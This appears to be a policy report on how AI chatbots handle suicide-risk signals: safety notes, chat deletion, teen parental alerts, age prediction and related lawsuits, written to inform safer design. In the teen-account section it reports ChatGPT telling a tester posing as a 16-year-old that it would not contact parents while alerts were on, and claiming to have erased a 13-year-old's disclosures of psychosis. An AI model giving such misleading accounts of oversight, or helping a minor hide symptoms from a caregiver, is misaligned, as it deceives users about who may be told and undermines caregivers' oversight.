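A note should always specify whom the risk concerns. According to Anthropic's protocol, its banner can appear when a user wants help for someone else or is working on fiction with significant themes of suicide. That is reasonable for a banner, which the user can dismiss. But if a provider used the same detector to write notes without recording whom the conversation was about, it would mark worried parents and novelists as people at risk.

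Existing systems use very different time limits. Stamatis and colleagues report that when Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. That extra monitoring would have ended eleven days before Colin asked about his car. Anthropic's seven-year limit is far too long to use for warnings about distress, since a warning kept that long would still be on Colin's account when he was asking how to get his baby to sleep.

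Keeping notes longer also increases the share of users who have a false one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of users who are not at risk each week, and each week's errors are independent. At any time, about 4% of these users would have a false note if notes lasted four weeks, and about 41% if they lasted a year. In practice, the detector would wrongly flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the share would be smaller, but it would still rise with every extra month.

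A note that expired 30 days after the most recent sign would cover Colin, but it would help less for someone whose crises are far apart. In the Carrier lawsuit, the alleged disclosures were mostly months apart, so a 30-day note could have linked at most the last two. A longer limit might be worthwhile after an explicit disclosure, because the warning is then more likely to be true.

There is also a practical reason not to let a note outlast its source. If Colin deletes the day-9 chat and OpenAI erases its copy within 30 days, nobody can then check a disputed note against what he wrote.

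### Who can use, see and correct the note

OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The effect of this rule depends on whether the system reads the note before or after it judges the new message. If the system opens the note only after finding the message worrying, it will never do so for a question about car paperwork. To help Colin, the system has to read the note alongside the question and then decide whether to let it affect the reply. Some process would therefore read the note in every chat he starts, even when he only wants a recipe.

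That makes ruling out other uses more important. A provider could promise not to use the notes for advertising, personalisation, training or decisions about banning an account. The promise would matter because, as *AI and Suicide Prevention* observes, current chatbots lack protections equivalent to those US law gives medical records. OpenAI's European policy allows it to share personal data with authorities to protect the safety of its users or the public, with no exception for safety summaries.

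Using a safety note to involve another person should require more evidence than using it to change the chatbot's tone. OpenAI's staff review each case before the company alerts an adult user's Trusted Contact, and the alert contains no transcript, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. If false alarms were as common as in the earlier example, calling the police on the basis of unreviewed notes would send officers to far more people who were safe than people in danger.

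It is harder to decide whether Colin should be able to read his own note. It might upset him, and if he shares a tablet, someone else might see it first. But if he can't see the note, he can't learn why the assistant has become more cautious or discover that it has confused him with a friend. ChatGPT can list the past chats and memories it used to personalise a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the reply.

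A reasonable compromise is to show the note only when the user asks for it and re-enters their password, and never in a chat. European users may have a legal basis for asking, since OpenAI's policy recognises a right of access to personal data, and a note attached to someone's account seems to qualify.

Users also need a way to correct the note. ChatGPT users can type a correction to the memory summary, and businesses that use Private Safety Processing can appeal. OpenAI describes no way to correct or appeal a wrong safety summary, even though such a note is more sensitive than most of what memory contains.

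When a user corrects a safety note, the system can keep the original and add the user's explanation with the date. Someone at risk might claim, perhaps out of embarrassment, that a true disclosure was fiction, and deleting the note would lose the warning. Whether the user can insist on having the note erased is a separate decision. If Colin explains on day 20 that he is moving in with his sister and has no room for the guitar, the system could add that too, and his next question about the move would look much less alarming.

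## Designing the moment when someone in distress starts afresh

Colin doesn't see a safety note, but he does see what happens when he presses a button to reset, and the product can either show him something at that point or let him carry on. Late on day 9, he might open a temporary chat straight after writing that he can't see anything getting better. He might delete that conversation the next morning. Or he might read a reply that offers a crisis line, then open an ordinary new chat about something else.

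A designer could leave each of these moments alone, explain what the company keeps, or show a crisis line once. The product could also offer to save the user's written safety plan. Stronger measures are a short undo period, a delay or a block.

### What the user stands to lose

Someone who opens a temporary chat just after a disclosure may be about to say more, and may be willing to say it only there. An interruption could stop them. The earlier conversation is still in their history, so they haven't lost anything yet.

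If a user deletes a disclosure of distress, they also delete the assistant's reply, which may have included a helpline number or a list of things that get them through a bad night. Starting an ordinary new chat erases nothing. It usually means the user wants to talk about something else, and the main danger is that the assistant drops the earlier subject completely.

Current products do little at any of these moments. A ChatGPT user who opens a temporary chat only has to choose whether to personalise it, and OpenAI describes no extra step for someone who has just been in distress.

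OpenAI and Anthropic offer crisis support during a conversation rather than when a user resets it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT gives local crisis resources, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. Anthropic's crisis banner also appears during an active chat. In 2025 OpenAI added gentle reminders to take a break, but these appear during long sessions, not when someone leaves one.

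### What crisis panels and prompts achieve

Search engines began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined ten months of anonymous searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% made another suicide-related search later, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Google displayed notices in all four places and Bing only in the United States and the United Kingdom, but later suicide-related searches did not differ significantly between the two search engines in any of the four places.

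The notices therefore seem harmless, and any effect on searching is small. But a person can ring a number on the screen without clicking anything, so search logs can't show whether anyone called.

In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues report that their advertisement for the US helpline appeared 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 appearances. Google's own helpline banner was probably on many of the same pages, so some people may have passed over it and then clicked on an advertisement for the same number. The researchers mention "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything on a page that looks like a banner. They had no comparison group, so some of the callers might have called anyway.

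The second campaign, in Australia, linked to a page with helplines, calming activities and stories from people who had been suicidal. People whose searches explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked least often, 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for people searching for help. A panel may therefore be least likely to persuade people in the greatest need.

Two randomised trials tested whether a better message helps. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app that ran on services such as Facebook Messenger. Software had identified a possible crisis in each user's post, with human moderators judging uncertain cases. Everyone then saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked half of them how likely they were to use the services, and those who said they weren't very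 likely to could tap on a worry and read a short answer to it.

People's most common worry was that they just wanted to chat (53%), followed by not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%). Several hours later, 48.9% of those who had been offered these answers reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who hadn't. Only 41% of participants replied to the follow-up. If none of the rest had used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of about four people in every hundred. One of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

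Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on a Dutch helpline's website in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, but it did not increase contact. They randomly assigned a tailored or general message to 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general group. The tailored group did say they were slightly more likely to make contact later.

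Fewer than 10% of people who take the site's self-test normally go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group chose the helpline. The trial's volunteers may differ from ordinary visitors, but a plain, visible choice may matter more than persuasive wording.

Koko's approach carries over fairly well to the conversation itself, because a chatbot can answer worries about the police in its normal reply. The answers have to be accurate. Koko told users that emergency visits happened in less than 1% of cases, while the later figure for 988 calls, which includes dispatches the caller agreed to, is about 2%. Neither trial involved interrupting people while they were deleting something or looking for privacy, when a message about crisis services could feel like surveillance.

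### Safety plans and the calls that follow them

The best-known evidence for safety plans comes from hospitals. In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared cohorts of patients who had come to emergency departments with suicide-related concerns. Some made a safety plan and received follow-up calls, and the others had usual care. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a review that summarises this work, reports that the plan and calls cut suicidal behaviour by about half over six months and doubled the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

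Other studies mostly agree for adults, though some found smaller effects. Brown University (2017) reported that screening, safety planning and phone calls lowered the relative risk of a new attempt by 20% among nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021), which pooled earlier studies, found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour but no effect on suicidal thoughts. About 16 people had to receive the intervention for one to benefit.

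A newer review of 36 randomised trials covered about 9,500 adults who had attempted suicide. Those who received a brief intervention, such as a safety plan, a short course of therapy or regular contact, were 28% less likely to try again, according to the University of Zurich's *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt*. The researchers have not yet established what digital versions can do.

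Other results are disappointing. Psychiatric News' *Suicidality Interventions Show Little Efficacy Among Military Personnel* describes a review of 24 trials, including some of crisis planning, that found no significant effect overall. SickKids' *Study investigates efficacy of safety planning interventions for suicide prevention* reports no significant benefit for children and adolescents when a safety plan was the only intervention.

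A pop-up that offers Colin a blank safety plan when he presses delete would have very little in common with the treatments that worked. Patients made their plans with a clinician, and in several studies somebody phoned them afterwards. Boudreaux, Brown and colleagues (2017) point out in *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide* that making a plan often takes 20 minutes or more. They built an online version that people could complete alone, but tested only whether it was usable.

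Saving a plan that already exists is much easier to justify. If Colin and the assistant wrote one on day 9, deleting the chat could leave him without it when he needs it. *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* reports a pilot trial in which the more often people opened their plan in an app, the more their suicidal thoughts fell. The analysis covered only 26 people, and those who were recovering may have been more willing to open their plans.

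When Colin and the assistant finish writing the plan, the assistant should offer to save it while he is still thinking about it. He could download it, copy it onto paper or decline. The delete button would then need no special prompt, and the product wouldn't have to search for a plan in a conversation he was trying to delete.

### Choosing what to show

The table sets out the likely effects of each option. Nobody has tested most of these options in a chatbot, so the entries are judgements based on evidence about other services and about how users react to monitoring.

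| Option | Opening a temporary chat just after a disclosure | Deleting the disclosure | Opening an ordinary new chat after a crisis reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Leaves him free to say more, perhaps with a wrong idea of what the company keeps | Respects his choice, but a mistaken deletion is permanent | Usually suitable if help stays within reach |
| Plain notice of what is kept | Useful if everyone gets the same one | Useful if everyone gets the same one | Unnecessary, because nothing has gone |
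| Crisis line shown once | May make him feel watched | May help a few people, but can expose the disclosure | Better as a button that stays in place |
| Offer to save a safety plan | Badly timed | Useful only if he has a plan and hasn't saved it | A link to a saved plan could help |
| Short undo period | No use, because nothing has gone | Prevents accidental loss | No use |
| Delay | May send him to another assistant | Keeps the words on his screen | Gets in the way of unrelated questions |
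| Block | Removes a place to talk | Takes away control of his own history | Cuts him off when he may need help |

OpenAI and Anthropic already keep a copy of a deleted chat for a while, so they could let the user restore it for the first ten seconds without storing anything longer. The chat should vanish from the screen immediately, and the undo button should disappear after ten seconds. A "recently deleted" folder would protect against mistakes for longer, but it would also give a suspicious partner an obvious place to look.

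Delaying a deletion has a different effect from letting the user undo it. Suppose the product made Colin wait 24 hours before his day-9 chat disappeared. The company would gain no information, because it would have kept a copy anyway. The delay would only give Colin, and anyone else who used his tablet, another 24 hours in which they could read the chat.

Blocking a temporary chat is even worse, because Colin could open a competitor's assistant in under a minute or say nothing to anyone. Some participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study did respond to monitoring by hiding their suicidal thoughts to avoid a phone call.

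A product might instead let Colin continue if he ticks a box promising that he is safe. Doctors once used a similar no-suicide contract, in which a patient agreed not to act on suicidal thoughts. *Safety Planning*, a review of care for patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, found no evidence that such contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, and warns that patients may hide their thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A tick-box would also give Colin a reason to lie, so the company could be reassured by a false record.

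Some of the best ideas for an ordinary new chat come from people who have needed help. In *Developing a Mobile App for Young Adults with Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, participants wanted to be able to reach crisis resources from every screen. One suggested a speech bubble that disappears but leaves its button on the screen. A chatbot could similarly show every user a support button at all times.

The assistant could also ask Colin on day 9 whether he would like it to check how he is doing the next time they talk. This would be a modest version of the follow-up calls in the hospital studies, and it resembles the calls that Samaritans arranges only if the caller agrees. Some people who need the check would decline it, but a safety note could still make the assistant more careful with them, and the assistant would not raise the earlier conversation unasked.

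### When friction becomes manipulation

Even when a company has good reasons to slow a user down, it can do so in a way that takes the decision away from them. European and Californian privacy rules both offer ways to tell when this happens.

In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on deceptive design in social media. One pattern they cover is emotional steering, in which a company uses words or images to make people feel frightened, guilty or safe so that they choose against their privacy interests. Another is making the more private option take more steps than the less private one. The data protection law that the guidelines interpret also covers chatbots.

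California's privacy regulations require symmetry in choice, meaning that the more private option must not be longer or harder to use than the less private one. An interface can count as a dark pattern, or manipulative design, because of its effect on people's choices, even if the company meant well. The regulations do let a business ask someone to confirm an online deletion request, so a single "Are you sure?" is not manipulative in itself. These rules were written for formal privacy requests, and deleting one chat may not legally count as one, but the tests are still useful to designers.

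By these standards, designers can tell Colin that deletion is permanent and ask him to confirm it. Even if they sincerely worry about his safety, they shouldn't make him read about the dangers of isolation first, or hide the delete button under a large one marked "Stay supported".

OpenAI's interests make this harder. If it urged distressed users to save their temporary chats so that ChatGPT could support them, it could also gain sensitive conversations for training. An honest offer would let Colin save only his plan or the helpline number and leave the rest temporary.

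### When a prompt exposes a disclosure

In Van der Burgt and colleagues' trial, about 11% of participants said they avoided the helpline because they feared people would find out. For someone with that fear, even a well-worded prompt can be dangerous if it appears only after a disclosure, because anyone who sees it and knows the rule can infer the disclosure.

Suppose that one deletion in 50 involves a chat with a disclosure, and a product shows a special prompt for 80% of those deletions and, by mistake, for 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 deletions, the prompt would appear about 26 times, and 16 of those would involve a real disclosure. A partner looking over the user's shoulder who guessed that the chat contained a disclosure would have a 2% chance of being right before seeing the prompt and about a 62% chance after seeing it, even if its wording was neutral.

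If every deletion brings up the same notice, the partner learns nothing from it. The undo period, the support button and any delay should also be the same whatever the user wrote. The confirmation box shouldn't repeat the chat's title, because an automatic title such as "Feeling hopeless" would reveal as much as a warning. The company also shouldn't send an email confirming that the user has deleted a sensitive conversation.

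If a product shows every user the same deletion notice, it cannot single out the person in danger, so some people who would have responded to a crisis line at that moment won't see one. The assistant therefore has to offer help properly in the conversation, before the user deletes anything.

### Two notices for Colin

On the morning of day 10, Colin opens the chat from the night before and presses delete. His provider keeps deleted chats for up to 30 days, and its safety notes expire after 30 days. It could show him this:

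> **Delete this chat?**
>
> It will leave your history now. You can undo this for 10 seconds.
>
> We keep a copy for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Saved memories and files stay until you delete them separately. If our safety systems have made a note from any of your chats, it expires after 30 days, even if you delete the chat.
>
> Delete | Cancel
>
> Help and support

Or it could show him this:

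> **Colin, we're worried about you**
>
> Last night you told us you were thinking of ending your life. If you delete this chat, we won't be able to keep you safe. Please call a crisis line first.
>
> Keep me safe | Delete anyway (available in 24 hours)

The second notice is kindly meant, but it turns Colin's remark that he couldn't see anything getting better into a statement about suicide that he never made. It also wrongly implies that deletion removes the company's information at once. One button makes keeping the chat sound like the only safe choice, and the other makes him wait a day. He may well conclude that he shouldn't confide in the assistant again.

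The first notice is dull, and every user sees it whenever they delete a chat. It lists which copies remain and for how long, including the safety note, which Colin might otherwise never have heard of. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a similarly plain approach, in which the research team told participants that it might see which crisis service they selected but could not see what they wrote to that service.

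The first notice doesn't name a crisis line, because the assistant should have given Colin one the night before, and the support link is there if he wants it again. If his sister is sitting next to him when he presses delete, the screen shows her only that he is deleting a chat.

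## Setting memory and history controls on teen accounts

Colin is an adult, so he alone decides whether to delete a chat. A teenager's parent can change some of the settings that control what an assistant remembers, and may receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in danger.

Suppose Colin's sister has a 15-year-old son, Danny. On Sunday night Danny writes to ChatGPT that everyone would be better off without him. On Thursday he asks for help with a goodbye message to his football team. His mother wants someone to notice if he is at risk, but she doesn't want ChatGPT to become his closest friend.

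### What Danny's mother can change

Either Danny or his mother can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. She can link with several teenagers, but he can link with only one parent or guardian. Either can undo the link at any time. If Danny does, OpenAI notifies his mother, and she can no longer manage his settings or receive alerts about that account.

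While the accounts are linked, she controls about a dozen settings, which Danny can see but not change. They include quiet hours, when he cannot use ChatGPT, and a filter for sensitive content. She can also decide whether OpenAI trains its models on his conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed training as off by default, but OpenAI now lists it as on, so a parent who linked accounts in the summer should check the setting again.

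The memory setting, "Reference saved memories", is on by default where memory is available, though it may be off in some regions. As on an adult's account, turning it off also stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats but does not delete them. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a long chat that Danny opened last week may continue under the old setting.

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) told parents they could disable "memory or chat history". The current controls have no setting that stops ChatGPT from saving chats, so parents should read the phrase as a limit on what ChatGPT can recall.

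Danny's mother never sees his conversations, his list of chats or what he is doing at the moment. Even if she receives an alert, OpenAI's support staff cannot give her the transcript.

### From a message to an alert

An alert starts with an automated system that looks for signs of serious self-harm concerns. If it flags Danny's Sunday message, a small team of trained reviewers judges whether he is in acute distress. If they think he is, OpenAI contacts his mother by email, text message or push notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that full-time employees review everything flagged before the company alerts a parent, and that it aims to send the alert within an hour.

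The message briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it does not quote Danny. OpenAI also sends alerts about possible disordered eating and about some conversations involving violence.

OpenAI accepted at launch that some alerts would be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) added that the company was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

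Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives the full results of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of alerts. The linked accounts that produced no alerts were new, and testers spent between a few minutes and an hour on each, discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

The testers did receive four alerts on two other accounts, which they had used for weeks. On one account, before OpenAI introduced its teen version in August 2026, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived three days after it. On the other account, after the teen version was introduced, two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Those two did not include the time of the conversation, and the testers received no more alerts as they continued testing.

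OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time and others for more. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation that alerts depend on the history an account has built up rather than on how serious a single disclosure is.

If alerts depend on an account's history, resets could weaken them, because a teenager who split his conversations between temporary chats or several accounts might never build up enough history. But the older accounts also gave OpenAI's systems far more chances to detect a risk. On those accounts, testers sent 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource, and received four alerts, or about one for every 200 prompts.

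Suppose every serious prompt has the same one-in-200 chance of producing an alert, whatever came before it. If testers sent 30 such prompts on each of 12 new accounts (an invented number), they would have about a 16% chance of receiving no alerts. The test therefore can't establish that history matters. Whether or not it does, a parent could easily hear nothing after an explicit disclosure. The testers had seen mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes.

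### Temporary chats and deletion on a teenager's account

OpenAI does not exclude teenagers in its description of temporary chats, and its parental controls have no setting for temporary chats or for deleting chats. As far as the documents show, Danny can open a temporary chat or delete an old chat, and his mother can prevent either only by blocking ChatGPT altogether during quiet hours.

If memory is off on a teen's account, choosing a personalised temporary chat should not turn it back on. OpenAI says that account restrictions take priority over the choice between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat.

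OpenAI doesn't say whether alerts work in temporary chats. It does name some places where particular alerts don't work. For example, alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chat but not Work or Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat, which its reviewers could read, but it hasn't promised alerts for these chats, so parents shouldn't rely on them.

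OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens if Danny deletes the Sunday chat while a reviewer is considering it. The reviewer could use the retained copy to finish the review. Deleting the chat can't withdraw an alert his mother has already received.

Danny's mother can't see his chats through her linked account, so deleting them hides something from her only if she looks at his phone. A switch that blocked temporary chats would therefore mainly help parents who inspect their children's devices, and some teenagers would lose the only place where they were willing to talk. Making alerts work in temporary chats, and telling teenagers that they do, would protect more of them, although the warning would discourage some from talking.

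A teenager can also ask ChatGPT to forget what they have told it. On a linked account registered to a 13-year-old, one tester described several signs of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but recommended speaking to an adult. Common Sense Media considers this a breach of OpenAI's rules for under-18s, under which the assistant should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

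The parent could not have read those memories anyway, so removing them hid nothing from her directly. Without them, though, ChatGPT's later replies might no longer take the symptoms into account. ChatGPT's statement also doesn't prove that it deleted anything.

### Choosing between memory and alerts

The strongest reason to turn memory off is to reduce the risk that a teen becomes attached to the chatbot. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that a child is less likely to form a relationship with a chatbot that remembers less about them. Engadget's reporter recommends turning memory off, and cites a Drexel University study in which personalisation and memory made it harder for young people to break away from a chatbot.

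Turning memory off also limits the profile a company can build. When Common Sense Media created its teen accounts, personalised advertising, which can draw on memory, was on by default. But its testers saw no advertisements on the 13-year-olds' free accounts they checked, and OpenAI says it does not show advertisements to teenagers.

When the controls first appeared, Common Sense Media nevertheless advised parents to leave memory on. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, said in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* that memory helps students revising over several weeks, and that it may help ChatGPT to recognise distress across conversations and notify parents. Torney also warned that memory can create a false sense of intimacy, and thought reasonable parents might turn it off.

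His second reason is weaker now than when he gave it in 2025, because OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which can carry a warning forward when memory is off. OpenAI also doesn't describe memory as part of the process that produces an alert. But the testers who received alerts had memory on, so we can't tell from their results whether alerts work as well with it off.

The table applies the four combinations to Danny. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, though a parent can opt out.

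| Settings | What ChatGPT could use on Thursday | What his mother might learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on, alerts on | Sunday's remark, if memory or a search retrieves it; safety context in rare cases | That reviewers have a serious concern | He may grow attached to ChatGPT, or say less because of the alerts |
| Memory off, alerts on | The current chat; safety context in rare cases | That reviewers have a serious concern | ChatGPT is less likely to connect a vague remark with a later one |
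| Memory on, alerts off | The same as in the first row | Nothing from OpenAI | ChatGPT may have the warning while no adult in his life does |
| Memory off, alerts off | The current chat; safety context in rare cases | Nothing from OpenAI | Almost everything depends on the reply he gets on Sunday |

Turning memory off and leaving alerts on seems the best choice for a parent worried mainly about attachment. This removes the feature most likely to make ChatGPT feel like a friend and, according to OpenAI, leaves the alerts and safety context in place. If Danny relies on ChatGPT to keep track of a year's schoolwork, his mother might reasonably leave memory on. With either setting, the absence of an alert doesn't mean that he is well.

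The reply on Sunday matters in all four rows. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94% of replies that needed a crisis resource, up from 87% before the teen version. But it named a crisis line in only 77% of its replies about suicide and self-harm, down from 88%. The model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not have caused either difference.

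Leaving alerts on is not always safe. One of the invented teenagers in the tests lived with an abusive father, and an alert sent to him could have put her in more danger. She could unlink her account, but OpenAI would notify him. OpenAI allows only one linked parent or guardian and describes no way for a teenager to name another adult to receive the alert. A better design would let reviewers withhold an alert when the conversation suggests that the parent is the threat, and direct the teenager to outside help.

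### What teenagers and experts think of being watched

OpenAI says it must balance parents' controls against teenagers' own privacy rights. The trial with Californian pupils suggests why, since a promise of confidentiality made them more willing to confide in a doctor. The trial didn't cover parental alerts from a chatbot, so we don't know how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert their parents.

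Misleading them about the alerts would make the problem worse. On a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact the teenager's parents, even though alerts were on. The model itself may send no messages to parents, but OpenAI's reviewers might. If Danny confided in ChatGPT because of such a promise and his mother then received an alert, he would have good reason to feel deceived.

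When a parent and teenager link their accounts, the provider could tell the teenager: "Your parent can't read your chats. If our reviewers think you may be in serious danger, we may tell them, but we won't show them what you wrote." ChatGPT should give the same answer whenever a teenager asks what their parent can see.

Some experts object to how much these controls require of parents. Emily Cherkin, a campaigner on technology in schools and a mother of two teenagers, told Consumer Reports that companies should build safer products instead of expecting parents to find and change settings. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They also asked OpenAI how many families had linked their accounts. Without that number, nobody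 outside the company can estimate how many teenagers the alerts could reach.

### When ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult

Danny's protections also depend on whether OpenAI knows that he is 15. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places an account in the teen version of ChatGPT if the user's stated age, a verified age or OpenAI's own prediction indicates that the user is under 18. The prediction uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the prediction can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up.

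An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, for example with a selfie. OpenAI then stops predicting the account holder's age.

The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to notice. Common Sense Media's testers wrote as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. When told the user was 13, ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version, so they lacked the teen protections for the whole test. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns over time.

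The account's settings show whether OpenAI treats the user as under 18. They are a better guide than a reply that mentions the child's age, which could easily mislead a parent.

Mistakes about age can also undo an existing link. If OpenAI decides that Danny has turned 18, it notifies him and his mother, removes her controls and stops the alerts. He can say that he is still under 18 and start an age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. His mother may be able to invite him again, but he would have to accept. A provider could reduce the damage by keeping alerts on until someone confirms the change.

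If Danny uses ChatGPT without signing in, the memory setting his mother chose doesn't apply, and OpenAI has no linked parent to alert. OpenAI describes age prediction as working on accounts. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked how well the company detected teenagers who were signed out or had given a false age. A company could require everyone to sign in, but adults with good reasons to want anonymous access would lose it.

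### Teenagers on Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI

Danny's mother can't assume that another assistant would be better at noticing a pattern. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab and judged all of them unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The assistants had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide, but they missed warning signs scattered through a conversation. The companies have since released newer models, so the results don't show how the current versions compare, but they are a reason to test them.

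How each company stores chats also limits the alerts it could offer. If a teenager's Gemini account followed the general rules for temporary chats, Google could review Danny's Sunday message promptly, but the ordinary copy of it would be deleted by Thursday.

Meta says it cannot read Incognito Chat conversations, so a reviewer has no role. An alert would have to come from software inside the sealed environment or on the phone, and it would weaken the promise that nothing leaves the chat. Checking ages before a session starts matters more for this mode than for the others, because Meta could not tell from the conversation afterwards that the user was a child.

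In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Kentucky alleges that the age checks and content filters on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, are ineffective or easy to bypass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. If the allegation is right, stricter rules for minors would do little until the company could tell which users were minors.

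### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed a separate suit in its own state court, but they coordinated the suits and share lawyers, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products harmed children and other users. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. No court has established these claims.

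Arizona's suit is the most relevant to parental alerts. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Some of the states' allegations may concern events before OpenAI introduced its teen version in August, but the states argue that adding safeguards doesn't prove ChatGPT is now safe enough. OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says it will keep improving them.

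Later suits deal with the controls more directly. Texas, which sued on 23 October, complains that the controls are optional and that parents receive alerts only in limited circumstances. It wants the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. Oregon, which sued on 17 November, alleges that the teen version did not alert parents when young users asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health, as KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports.

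In June, Florida alleged that OpenAI had turned memory on by default and collected sensitive information without giving parents of children under 13 a way to consent, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* reports that some of the eight states want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. Depending on its wording, a deletion order could also cover safety summaries and flags about teenagers at risk. To protect both privacy and safety, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI could keep those records, for how long, and whether it could use them for anything other than making replies safer or sending alerts.

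## Handling logged-out use, new accounts and changes of provider

Safety notes, parental alerts and memory settings are all tied to an account. If Colin opens a temporary chat on day 20, he is still signed in, so his provider can link his question about the car to what he wrote on day 9, whether or not it does so. If he asks while logged out, from a new account or in another company's assistant, the provider that receives the question can't make that link.

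People often leave accounts behind for ordinary reasons. If Colin had signed up with his warehouse email address, he might have lost the account when he lost the job. Others leave over privacy concerns. In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, Harvey (2026), cited a Canadian survey in which 52% of people had deleted an account for that reason, though the question wasn't specific to chatbots.

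### The two accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI to explain the company's part in the events (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

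She also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who come back after a ban, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

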